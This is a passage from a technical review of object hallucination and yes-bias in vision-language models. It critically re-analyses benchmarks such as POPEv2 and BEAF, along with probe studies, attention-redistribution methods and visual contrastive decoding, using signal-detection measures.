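The Qwen2-VL models got worse as they got larger. The 2B model rejected 94.2% of the masked objects and the 72B model only 64.2%. The 2B model answered yes less readily and missed more visible objects, but its d′ was also higher, so its threshold for answering yes explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that better visual processing helps more than a larger language model, and point to models that process images at variable resolution, such as LLaVA-NeXT. But all three Qwen2-VL models do that, so resolution cannot explain why the largest did worst. A larger language model might infer more from the surroundings about what a patch hides, but the paper does not test this, and size made little difference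 in the LLaVA and InternVL2 families.

The paper also states that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training. It bases this on LLaVA-1.5, which had a higher F1 on masked photographs from COCO's validation set, which it had not seen, than on masked training images. The comparison covers only one model and two different sets of photographs, and F1 does not show which kind of error changed. Memory of particular pictures may play some part, but models make the same errors about pictures they were not trained on.

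### Covering an object and editing it out

A black patch is unnatural and can prompt a guess about what it hides. A person who saw a woman and a girl looking at a black rectangle on a table might well say that it covered a laptop, and would be right about the original photograph. Some of the yes answers in POPEv2 could be similar inferences, although that would not justify InternVL2's description of the laptop as open.

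Two other benchmarks avoid the patch by replacing the object with plausible background. Both use LaMa, an image-editing model, on COCO validation photographs. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 edited versions of 500 photographs, each with one category of object removed. Annotators retouched the edited images where traces such as a shadow or a cat's tail remained. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) built 5,504 pairs of original and edited images and discarded edits that left visible traces.

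BEAF compares a model's answers about an object before and after removing it from the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly changed its answer from yes to no in 32.6% of cases, answered yes both times in 61.3%, answered no both times in 6.0%, and changed from no to yes, which is wrong both times, in 0.1%. BEAF also asks about objects that the edit left alone, where the answer should stay the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its answer to only 5.6% of these questions, so editing an image does not by itself change the answers much.

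The next table compares the three benchmarks, with all figures in percent. For He and colleagues, it gives the share of pairs with both answers correct. This is almost the same as the true negative rate because these models recognized at least 98% of the objects in the original images.

| Model | POPEv2, no after masking | BEAF, no after editing | He and colleagues, both answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
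| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2 | – | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 65.8 | – | 55.9 |

The two editing benchmarks agree closely, and all four models did worse on edited images than on masked ones, which suggests that guesses about the patch did not cause most of the errors in POPEv2. But the benchmarks ask about different objects. POPEv2 leaves out small ones, and He and colleagues' results vary widely by category, with LLaVA-1.5-7B getting 75% of the animal pairs right but only 13% of the appliance pairs. Lan and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of the patch more reliably because it used the same photographs throughout. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes only somewhat less often when an unrelated object replaced the original than when a black rectangle covered it, so the patch may add some yes answers, but most occur without it.

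Editing may leave faint traces of the object. LaMa can also leave unrealistic artefacts, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Moon and colleagues used CLIP, the image encoder in many of these models, to compare the place where each object had been with the phrase "a photo of" that object. The similarity score fell only from 53.7 to 47.9 after editing. They suggest that the encoder may contribute to hallucination, but telling whether 47.9 is high would require a score for unrelated objects.

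Models also mention missing objects without being asked about them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *HII-DPO* that models tend to mention objects typical of a scene even after the visual evidence for them is gone.

More recent models have trouble recognising that part of an object is missing. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited an expected part out of each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether it was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models reported the part as visible in 93% to 98% of the originals. After the edit, the share of correct answers ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet's errors were mostly "hard to see" (40% of its answers) rather than "clearly visible" (16%), so some of them may be hedging.

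When Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part, most scores stayed below 75%. In another test, a model cropped a picture of an aeroplane to look for its missing horizontal stabilizer and concluded that the crop had cut it off. Real detectors also have difficulty with these pictures. When the threshold of the OWLv2 detector was low enough to find 80% of the parts in the originals, it also reported 58% of the removed ones. Some of the errors that appear to come from a model's persistent expectations may therefore be errors of perception.

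### What a probe finds inside LLaVA-1.5

To find where the model retains information about the masked object, Li and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the values in a model's internal state to predict a property, here whether the picture contains a dog. The model does not change. If the probe succeeds, the state contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

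The experiment covered one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one object:

1. The team collected 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and gave each to the model with the question "Is there a dog in the image?"
2. They recorded the output of the image encoder, the output of the connector, and the states of the language model after layers 1, 16 and 32 (the last).
3. They averaged each set of states over its tokens, separately for image and text, and fitted a probe to each average.
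4. They tested the probes on 177 photographs in which a black patch covered the dog.

Probes on the image tokens were right for 100% of the masked pictures at the start of the model and for 94.92% (168 pictures) in the last layer, the lowest result for any probe. Probes on the text tokens did better than that in the deeper layers. The model's own answers, taken from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", were right for 80.79% (143 pictures).

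Li and colleagues infer that the information is still present at the last layer but that the output layer fails to use it, so they locate the bias from training mainly in the output layer.

### Whether the output layer is at fault

The 14-point gap could come from a difference in threshold alone. The correct answer was no for all 177 test pictures, so a probe that always answered no would have scored 100%. The probes learned from equal numbers of pictures with and without dogs, which gives them a roughly neutral threshold. LLaVA-1.5-7B's threshold on POPEv2 was far from neutral (c = −0.9). Moving a threshold by about 0.8 on the same scale is enough to raise accuracy from 80.8% to 94.9% without any change in the information available. A fairer comparison would fit a threshold to the model's own yes and no scores on the 7,000 training pictures, then test both methods on pictures with and without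 dogs.

Another difference is that the probe uses an average over many tokens, while the output layer uses only the state at the last token of the prompt. Information about the dog could be present at the image tokens in layer 32 and never reach the last token. The fault would then lie in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A probe on the last token alone would test this.

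Even a successful probe there would not settle the matter, because the output layer is itself linear. Writing *w* for the row of weights that belongs to each word and *h* for the final state, the decision margin is:

score(yes) − score(no) = (w_yes − w_no) · h

The model uses the same two rows of its output layer, one for "Yes" and one for "No", whether the question is about a dog, a laptop or the colour of a car, while the probe's weights are fitted to dogs. To answer correctly, the model's earlier layers have to convert "there is no dog" into a state that scores higher for "No" than for "Yes". If they do not, the probe can correctly detect that there is no dog while the model answers "Yes", and one could attribute the error to the earlier layers as easily as to the output layer.

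The same problem affects a second piece of evidence in the paper. While LLaVA-1.5 captioned a picture of a remote control, a bed and a person, its output layer gave higher scores to absent objects that often appear with them, such as a TV, than to unrelated ones. But each score depends on both the layer's weights and the hidden state it receives, so the bias towards "TV" could already have been in the hidden state.

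A probe can find information that the model never uses. Thousands of labelled dog pictures are enough to train a good dog detector on top of most image encoders. To show that LLaVA-1.5 relies on the information a probe finds, one would have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### A comparable gap in text-only models

*Represented but misread* made several of these checks in November 2026, but only on language models without images, so it offers an analogy to object hallucination rather than evidence about it. In one test, the models had to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" true or false. Probes on the last token of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models (models before the post-training that turns them into assistants).

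Two of the base models nevertheless answered "False" to almost everything. The d′ of their answers was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Since a biased threshold cannot make d′ negative, Apertus must have ranked false statements above true ones. After fine-tuning on example conversations, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. The probes' scores stayed at their maximum, so the training had changed how the models used information they already encoded.

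The study combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers and output layer of the other. A hybrid with the first 12 of 32 layers from the fine-tuned Apertus and the rest from the base model answered almost perfectly (d′ = 4.15, the maximum for that test). The base model's output layer therefore worked well once it received a suitable state, which suggests that the change was not in the output layer. If LLaVA-1.5 is similar, its wrong answers about masked dogs could begin well below the output layer.

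Post-training did not always help. It lowered the d′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average when they had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, although probes could separate the two kinds of text.

### Retraining only the output layer

Li and colleagues built a correction on their diagnosis. Obliviate changes only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters. The model first writes new captions for images from its training data, and a program finds the objects in them that are not in the picture. It then cuts out the phrase around each one, such as "there is a chair", so that training does not penalize the correct parts of the caption. The loss has two terms:

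loss = −log p(correct answers) + α × log p(hallucinated phrases)

Minimizing the loss makes the correct answers more likely and the hallucinated phrases less likely, and α sets the strength of the second effect. The correct answers include both captions and responses to general instructions about pictures, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

The paper reports the true negative rate and the yes-rate after training, and recall can be calculated from these. The last column below is an estimate of the accuracy the original model would have reached with a neutral threshold and no other change. All figures are percentages.

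| Model | Recall | True negative rate | Accuracy | Original model, neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 → 82.0 | 49.0 → 84.2 | 72.2 → 83.1 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 77.4 | 72.7 → 80.6 | 79 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 → 85.8 | 66.2 → 80.0 | 79.5 → 82.9 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4 → 91.6 | 65.8 → 70.4 | 80.1 → 81.0 | 84 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 → 92.2 | 94.2 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 91.9 | 92 |
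| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 → 92.2 | 77.8 → 90.4 | 87.0 → 91.3 | 90 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 → 85.0 | 64.2 → 90.4 | 79.4 → 87.7 | 84 |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in LLaVA-1.5-7B's true negative rate from 49.0% to 84.2% to better perception. But recall also fell by 13 points, and a neutral threshold alone would have produced about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. For both LLaVA-NeXT models and Qwen2-VL-2B, Obliviate did no better than a neutral threshold.

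A smaller training run gives better evidence of real improvement. With 2,000 hallucinated captions instead of 12,000, and α at 0.02, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a true negative rate of 82.2%, and its F1 implies a recall of about 91%. Its accuracy was therefore about 87%, well above the 80% that a neutral threshold would give. Only the output layer had changed, so the final state must have contained information about the masked objects that the original output layer did not use. This supports part of the diagnosis more directly than the probe does, but it does not show that the output layer caused the problem. At an α of 0.05, the true negative rate fell back to 66.8% and the model sometimes repeated itself.

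It is less clear which part of the training helped. The hallucinated phrases come from captions, not from answers to yes/no questions. Qwen2-VL-2B, the only one of the seven models that had leaned towards no, moved slightly towards yes, which is unexpected if the training helped by making hallucinations less likely. Perhaps the ordinary training examples produced much of the improvement by making the answers more balanced. A run with α at zero would show whether they did, but the only values tested were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

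Outside POPEv2, the gains were largest for the oldest models. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's fell only from 15.7% to 15.3%. On the adversarial version of POPE, Li and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 rose from 77.6 to 84.5. Visual contrastive decoding, a correction applied while the model answers, raised the same score to 81.3 but left the true negative rate on POPEv2 at 49%. General abilities did not decline in the published tests, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's perception score on MME rose from 1273 to 1365. Training that model took 10 GPU hours. Retraining all its parameters took 26 and lowered its F1 on POPEv2 from 81.9 to 80.4.

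He and colleagues instead blame the shortage of training examples about absent objects, so they trained on edited images. Their method, oDPO, trains the model to give the same correct answer a higher probability with the original image than with a copy that has the mentioned object removed. On their benchmark, the share of pairs that LLaVA-1.5-7B got right rose from 39.2% to 61.7%, while recall fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Ordinary preference training on the same data, which contrasts text responses rather than images, left the share at 38.9%.

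That comparison suggests that contrasting the images matters, but the model may also have learned to recognize LaMa's edits, since LaMa was used to make both the training and test images. The result for LLaVA-NeXT-13B was less favourable. Its share of correct pairs rose from 55.9% to 63.1%, but its recall fell from 98.5% to 90.8%, and together these changes imply a lower d′.

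## Attention to system tokens as a cause of the yes-bias

LLaVA-1.5 can encode that an object is missing and still answer yes, so the model may lose this information before it answers. Many researchers suspect that the attention layers give too little weight to the image. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) instead blame attention to text that comes before the image and is unrelated to the picture or the question.

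### How a model divides its attention

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

weight of token j = softmax(q_i · k_j ÷ √d)

output for token i = Σ (weight of token j × v_j)

Here d is the number of entries in each key. The weights, called "attention", sum to one over all the system, image and question tokens (*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, 2026), so more attention to one part of the input leaves less for the others.

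The system part of the input consists of a marker that opens the sequence and a general instruction to the assistant. The image tokens come next, and then the question. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 image-text pairs to measure how LLaVA-1.5-7B divided its attention among these parts. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but after the second layer the system part received 85% of the attention.

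Much of that attention goes to a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the opening marker, a full stop or a line break. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens "attention sinks", and *See What You Are Told* (2025) found similar sinks among image tokens. A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has an unusually small value vector.

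Sinks are also common in newer models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that a single text token received 49% to 77% of the question's attention in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral families. The token's contribution was still 38% to 66% as large as the layer's whole output, so the sink does affect the output.

### Two hypotheses and a way to test them

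The image-centric hypothesis, as Chan and colleagues call it, is that models hallucinate mainly because they attend too little to the image. Their own system-mediated hypothesis is that redundant attention to the system tokens leaves too little for both the image and the question. They define attention to a part of the input as "insufficient" if increasing it improves performance, and "redundant" if removing it does not worsen performance.

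Their main intervention removes all attention from one part, the source s, and shares it between the other two in proportion to what they already had. If α is the total attention to a part, the new values are:

α′(s) = 0

α′(r) = α(r) + α(s) × α(r) ÷ (sum of α over the two recipients)

Suppose the system tokens have 0.70 of the attention, the image 0.20 and the question 0.10. Redistributing the system tokens' share in proportion to the other two gives the image 0.20 + 0.70 × (0.20 ÷ 0.30) = 0.67 and the question 0.10 + 0.70 × (0.10 ÷ 0.30) = 0.33. Both grow by a factor of 3.3, and the image still has twice as much attention as the question.

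Chan and colleagues reason that if the only problem were too little attention to the image, taking attention from the question should help about as much as taking it from the system part. But these two changes move very different amounts of attention. In the example, redistributing the question's share raises attention to the image only from 0.20 to 0.22. They also made a fairer comparison, moving the same system attention either to the image alone or to the question alone.

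### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiments changed layers 25 to 32, the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model. Changing the first half consistently hurt performance, and changing layers 17 to 24 gave no consistent gain. Four of the six benchmarks were introduced earlier in this report. The others are SugarCrepe, which pairs an image with two slightly different captions, and Winoground, whose paired captions use the same words in a different order. The table shows results in percent before and after redistributing system attention.

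| Benchmark | Correct share of yes | Yes-rate | Simple accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 83.7 → 88.4 | 78.6 → 84.7 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 9.8 → 19.1 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 21.6 → 34.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 57.5 → 62.8 | 15.2 → 25.9 |
| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 | 7.4 → 19.5 |
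| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 | 30.8 → 21.5 |

The yes-rate fell on every benchmark, and accuracy rose on all but MME. (The paired accuracies for MME cannot cover all of its pairs, because a model with 79% simple accuracy must get both answers right in at least 58% of them.)

On Winoground, most of the changes in answers were improvements. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 7.4% to 19.5%, while the share with both wrong rose from 0.6% to 3.7%. When each pair has opposite correct answers, the share with both wrong equals the paired accuracy minus (2 × simple accuracy − 1).

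Methods that increase attention to the image helped much less. PAI, from *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024), multiplies the image's attention scores and then contrasts the result with the model's output without the image. It left paired accuracy on Winoground at 7.6%. Doubling image attention in selected attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) gave 8.9%, and AD-HH, which suppresses text attention in the same heads, gave 6.6%.

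Removing system attention without giving it to the other parts also had little effect, with a paired accuracy of 8.1%. Under the formula, this keeps the same ratio of image attention to question attention as redistribution does, but does not multiply them by 3.3 as in the example. The benefit of redistribution therefore seems to come from increasing attention to the image and the question, not from removing system attention.

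### Why moving attention to the question worked best

The next table shows the HallusionBench results when Chan and colleagues took all the attention on one part of the input in these layers and moved it to another part. All figures are percentages.

| Transfer | Yes-rate | Simple accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 45.6 | 9.8 |
| System to question | 39.1 | 58.0 | 23.3 |
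| System to image | 65.8 | 51.5 | 15.1 |
| Question to image | 83.4 | 47.2 | 10.2 |
| Question to system | 84.1 | 46.7 | 10.0 |
| Image to question | 89.7 | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| Image to system | 88.8 | 45.4 | 9.3 |

System-to-question transfers also did best on NaturalBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground, where they scored one to three points higher than system-to-image transfers. The two were level on BEAF. These results are the strongest evidence against a purely image-centric account, because system-to-question transfers add no attention to the image.

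Chan and colleagues conclude that the question also receives too little attention. Attending to the question might help with a visual task because it follows the image, so earlier layers can copy information about the image into the question tokens. By layer 25, the model may be able to get what it needs from those tokens. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since removing all direct attention to the image barely changed the answers.

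Under the paper's hypothesis, moving attention from the question to the system part should make the imbalance worse, but it raised accuracy by one to three points on all five benchmarks other than MME. By the paper's definitions, this result would make attention to the question both insufficient and redundant. Perhaps disturbing these layers tends to make the model less likely to answer yes, whichever part gains attention.

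The gain on HallusionBench also looks smaller when compared with a model that always answers no, which would have a simple accuracy of 57.8%. The best transfer reaches 58.0% and the main intervention 53.3%. Of the three measures, only paired accuracy, on which always answering no scores zero, suggests better discrimination. But a random guesser's paired accuracy also rises when its yes-rate becomes less extreme. If it answers the two questions in a pair independently, each time saying yes with probability p, it scores p(1 − p). This is 9.2% at the model's original yes-rate and 23.8% at the new one, almost the same as the model's actual scores of 9.8% and 23.3%.

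### One model, very different yes-rates

Before any intervention, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 45 percentage points too often on Winoground and 8 points too rarely on MME. On POPE, its yes-rate was 49.7% on the random version, 52.1% on the popular version and 57.9% on the adversarial version. Recall was about 90% on all three, so the yes-rates differed because of false alarms. The false-alarm rates, calculated from the accuracies and yes-rates, were 9%, 14% and 26%. Jayakumar and Thilak measured a yes-rate of only 45% on the adversarial version, using a compressed copy of the model and a different prompt.

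Chan and colleagues explain this variation by the kind of detail a task requires. They propose that attention to the system part encourages the model to rely on coarse representations that blend image and text. These are often good enough for MME, which asks whether a picture shows a certain landmark or a scene such as a stable, but not for telling two nearly identical captions apart. The model then defaults to answering yes. They cite researchers who attribute this default to unbalanced training data.

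On this account, redistributing attention should improve accuracy on questions that depend on details and reduce it on questions that a general impression is enough to answer. The POPE results fit that pattern. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial version, but fell from 88.0% to 87.8% on the popular version and from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random version.

They also measured the cosine similarity between image and text representations in the late layers, expecting it to fall if the two became less blended. It fell on all seven benchmarks, from 0.127–0.139 to 0.087–0.100, but lower similarity does not show that the representations contain finer detail. Similarity fell about as much on MME, where accuracy dropped, as on Winoground, where accuracy rose.

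The proposed role of sinks is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that sinks encourage blending, but that paper argues that sinks help models avoid mixing information too much. Measuring similarity after removing system attention without redistributing it would help separate the effect of the sink from the effect of amplifying the image and question.

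### A change in threshold explains most of the pattern

A simpler explanation is that redistribution makes the model more reluctant to answer yes, whatever the task. The simple accuracies and yes-rates are enough to estimate d′ (discrimination) and c (the decision threshold, which is negative when the model favors yes), assuming the model always answered yes or no.

| Benchmark | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
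| BEAF | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.3 → +0.3 |
| HallusionBench | 0.2 → 0.3 | −1.3 → −0.3 |
| NaturalBench | 1.0 → 0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 1.6 → 1.5 | −1.8 → −1.4 |
| Winoground | 0.8 → 0.5 | −1.8 → −0.7 |
| MME | 1.7 → 1.6 | +0.3 → +0.7 |
| POPE, adversarial | 1.9 → 2.1 | −0.3 → +0.2 |
| POPE, popular | 2.4 → 2.5 | −0.1 → +0.4 |
| POPE, random | 2.6 → 2.7 | 0.0 → +0.5 |

The threshold moved towards no every time, by 0.4 to 1.1, while discrimination hardly changed. Accuracy rose where the model had answered yes far too often, but fell on MME and on the popular and random versions of POPE, where the yes-rate had been too low or close to correct. The original figures for SugarCrepe and Winoground depend on about four and ten misses respectively, so the apparent drop in discrimination on Winoground deserves little weight. The slight gain in discrimination on all three versions of POPE may be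 real.

This also explains how paired accuracy can rise without better perception. A model with an extreme threshold answers yes to both questions in a pair even when its evidence for the two differs. A more neutral threshold allows it to answer them differently based on that difference in evidence.

Two further results from Chan and colleagues support this. On NaturalBench, redistribution raised simple accuracy by almost six points on yes/no questions, but only from 68.9% to 69.3% on questions with the options A and B. Better access to visual detail should have helped with both. They also asked the model whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene, and to explain its answer. Redistribution changed the answer from yes to no, but the explanations before and after both described the topping as not typical.

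They reasonably take these results as evidence that the intervention acts specifically on the yes-bias. This specificity also makes it less likely that the intervention works by helping the model perceive finer detail in the image.

### Other evidence on attention to the image

A test of PAI gives the image-centric hypothesis little support. In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) ran PAI on the random version of POPE with and without the step that contrasts two outputs. Most of the gain came from that step, and amplifying image attention alone could lower the score.

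Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Tinted Frames* that attention to the image affects yes/no answers. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form. On questions from GQA, the relevant part of the picture received 19% of the attention when the question was open-ended and about 12% when it was yes/no. When they raised total image attention to its open-ended level, yes/no accuracy rose by 2.7 points on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, but by only about 0.2 on GQA. Directing attention to the relevant part without changing the total added 2.0 points on V* and 1.3 on GQA.

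Where attention falls within the image may therefore matter in more cases than how much attention the image gets, though these gains are in accuracy and do not show whether the yes-rate changed. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern for pictures with unusual counts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Models that gave the usual count attended less to the parts being counted, and amplifying attention to those parts reduced the error. *CounterCount* leaves out yes/no questions because of the yes-bias, citing Chan and colleagues.

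Moving attention away from sinks does not always help. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that shift attention from image sinks to the rest of the picture to reduce hallucination. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the relevant object at least doubled in some settings, but accuracy on V* stayed about the same.

### Larger and newer models

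Chan and colleagues repeated their experiments on three other models. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, redistribution again improved accuracy on every benchmark except MME, where accuracy fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. Giving the same answer to every question would have scored 50%, so the model must have swapped yes and no in many answers or given many answers that were neither.

The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gained little from redistribution. On Winoground, its yes-rate rose from 74.4% to 79.3% and its paired accuracy fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. Moving system attention to a single part of the input worked better. Moving it to the image raised accuracy on HallusionBench from 50.9% to 61.3%, a few points above the score for always answering no, and moving it to the question raised accuracy on SugarCrepe from 68.4% to 74.6%.

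Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model from another family, barely responded:

| Benchmark | Original | System attention redistributed | Question attention moved to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 89.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| HallusionBench | 69.1 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| MME | 86.6 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| NaturalBench | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| SugarCrepe | 77.1 | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Winoground | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

These figures are simple accuracies in percent. Redistributing system attention always did better than moving attention from the question to the image, which Chan and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis. They suggest that Qwen2-VL may already use attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and language model together.

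Removing late attention to the system part lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, which supports the claim that this attention is redundant. But giving the image and the question more attention raised scores by at most 0.3 points, so the results do not support the claim that the system part leaves too little for them. Without yes-rates for Qwen2-VL, it is also unclear whether the model had much yes-bias left to remove.

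## Corrections applied while the model answers, and what their POPE gains show

Redistributing attention is one of many corrections that change how a trained model answers without retraining it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a few months after POPE. Many later methods are variations on VCD, and most of the papers proposing them rely on POPE scores as evidence that the methods reduce hallucination.

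### How visual contrastive decoding works

The method assumes that a model relies more on prior expectations when the image is unclear. Leng and colleagues showed a model a black banana among other fruit and added increasing amounts of random noise to the picture. As they did so, "black" became less likely as the answer and the model favoured "yellow" and "green". If noise strengthens the influence of prior expectations, subtracting the noisy result from the normal one should leave an answer based on the image.

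VCD therefore runs the model on both the original picture and a very noisy copy, and combines the scores for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with original − α × score with noisy copy

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and Leng and colleagues used α = 1. For a yes/no question, let m be the decision margin (the score for yes minus the score for no) with the original picture and m′ the margin with the noisy copy. Then:

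adjusted margin = m + α(m − m′)

The correction moves the model away from whichever answer, yes or no, becomes more likely with the noisy copy. The table shows three invented cases with α = 1.

| Object | m | m′ | Adjusted margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic light, absent | +0.3 | +1.1 | −0.5 | wrong yes becomes a correct no |
| bicycle, present | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 | wrong no becomes a correct yes |
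| bench, absent | −0.5 | −1.6 | +0.6 | correct no becomes a wrong yes |

VCD was designed for the first case. In the other two, noise makes the model less likely to answer yes, so the subtraction pushes it towards yes whether or not the object is there.

VCD also has a plausibility rule, because subtraction can give a high score to a token that makes no sense. The rule discards every token whose probability with the original picture is less than a fraction β of the most likely token's. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1, so in a yes/no question the rule discards the less likely answer if it is less than a tenth as likely as the other, which means a margin larger than log 10, or about 2.3, in either direction.

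### The original gains on POPE

The next table gives some of Leng and colleagues' results on the COCO images, in percent, before and after VCD. The true negative rates follow from the accuracy and recall.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| | adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 85.2 → 78.5 |
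| Qwen-VL | random | 84.7 → 88.6 | 72.8 → 81.9 | 96.7 → 95.4 |
| | adversarial | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 86.5 |
| InstructBLIP | random | 80.7 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 82.2 → 89.7 |
| | adversarial | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 72.7 → 79.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but only InstructBLIP hallucinated less. With LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the whole gain came from recognizing more of the objects that were present, and both models answered yes for more absent objects than before.

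Reported gains are larger for later variants. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen and colleagues replaced the noisy copy with one hiding the most prominent 80% of the picture, as judged by a separate image model. On the adversarial questions, averaged over three image collections, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 77.4% with regular decoding, 79.4% with ordinary VCD and 81.9% with the new method. The accuracy and F1 together imply that recall and the true negative rate both rose by roughly four or five points over regular decoding, and a change in threshold alone could not raise both. However, the baseline may be weak, because its accuracy is close to the 76.0% average from Leng and colleagues' figures for the same three collections, and their baseline sampled its answers at random.

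### Random sampling as the baseline

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with direct sampling, in which the model draws its answer according to the probabilities. A model that gives "No" a probability of 90% then still answers yes about one time in ten. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, avoids these errors. The supplement to their paper compares several ways of choosing the token on the random version of POPE. (Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random.)

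| Choice of token | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.8 |
| Direct sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 | 4.4 |
| Top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 7.7 |

Accuracy with VCD hardly varies, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how much random sampling lowers the baseline's accuracy. Switching LLaVA-1.5 from direct sampling to greedy decoding, without any correction, accounts for 3.8 points of the 4.4-point gain.

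Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, trace this effect to the plausibility rule. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about a cell phone that is not in the picture, and gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. "Yes" is just under a tenth as likely as "No", so the rule removes it and sampling can only return the correct answer. They measured the effect by applying the rule to ordinary sampling, without a second picture. On POPE questions about GQA images, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models and three versions, while full VCD gained 2.0 points on average. The rule alone accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain on these questions.

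Yin and colleagues say that the rule reduces sampling to approximately greedy decoding, but their figures do not support this. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 75.1% of the time with sampling, 76.3% with the rule added and 80.9% with greedy decoding. The rule does nothing when the margin between the two scores is below 2.3, and such small margins are common on hard questions. In Jayakumar and Thilak's adversarial run on COCO images, the average margin was about 2.1 for true positives and 1.5 for true negatives.

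Some of the remaining gain may come from the subtraction for a reason unrelated to hallucination. If the noisy copy gives yes and no equal scores, m′ is zero and the adjusted margin is 2m. Doubling the margin never changes which answer is more likely, but it affects sampling in the same way as halving the temperature.

Greedy decoding removes the sampling problem from the comparison. Under it, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's recall on the random version of POPE from 76.3% to 84.6% but lowered its precision from 97.3% to 91.8%. The model found about 124 more of the 1,500 objects that were present. Although VCD is meant to reduce object hallucination, the model's false positives, which POPE defines as hallucinations, more than tripled, from 31 to about 114.

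### The shift towards yes, and two sham methods

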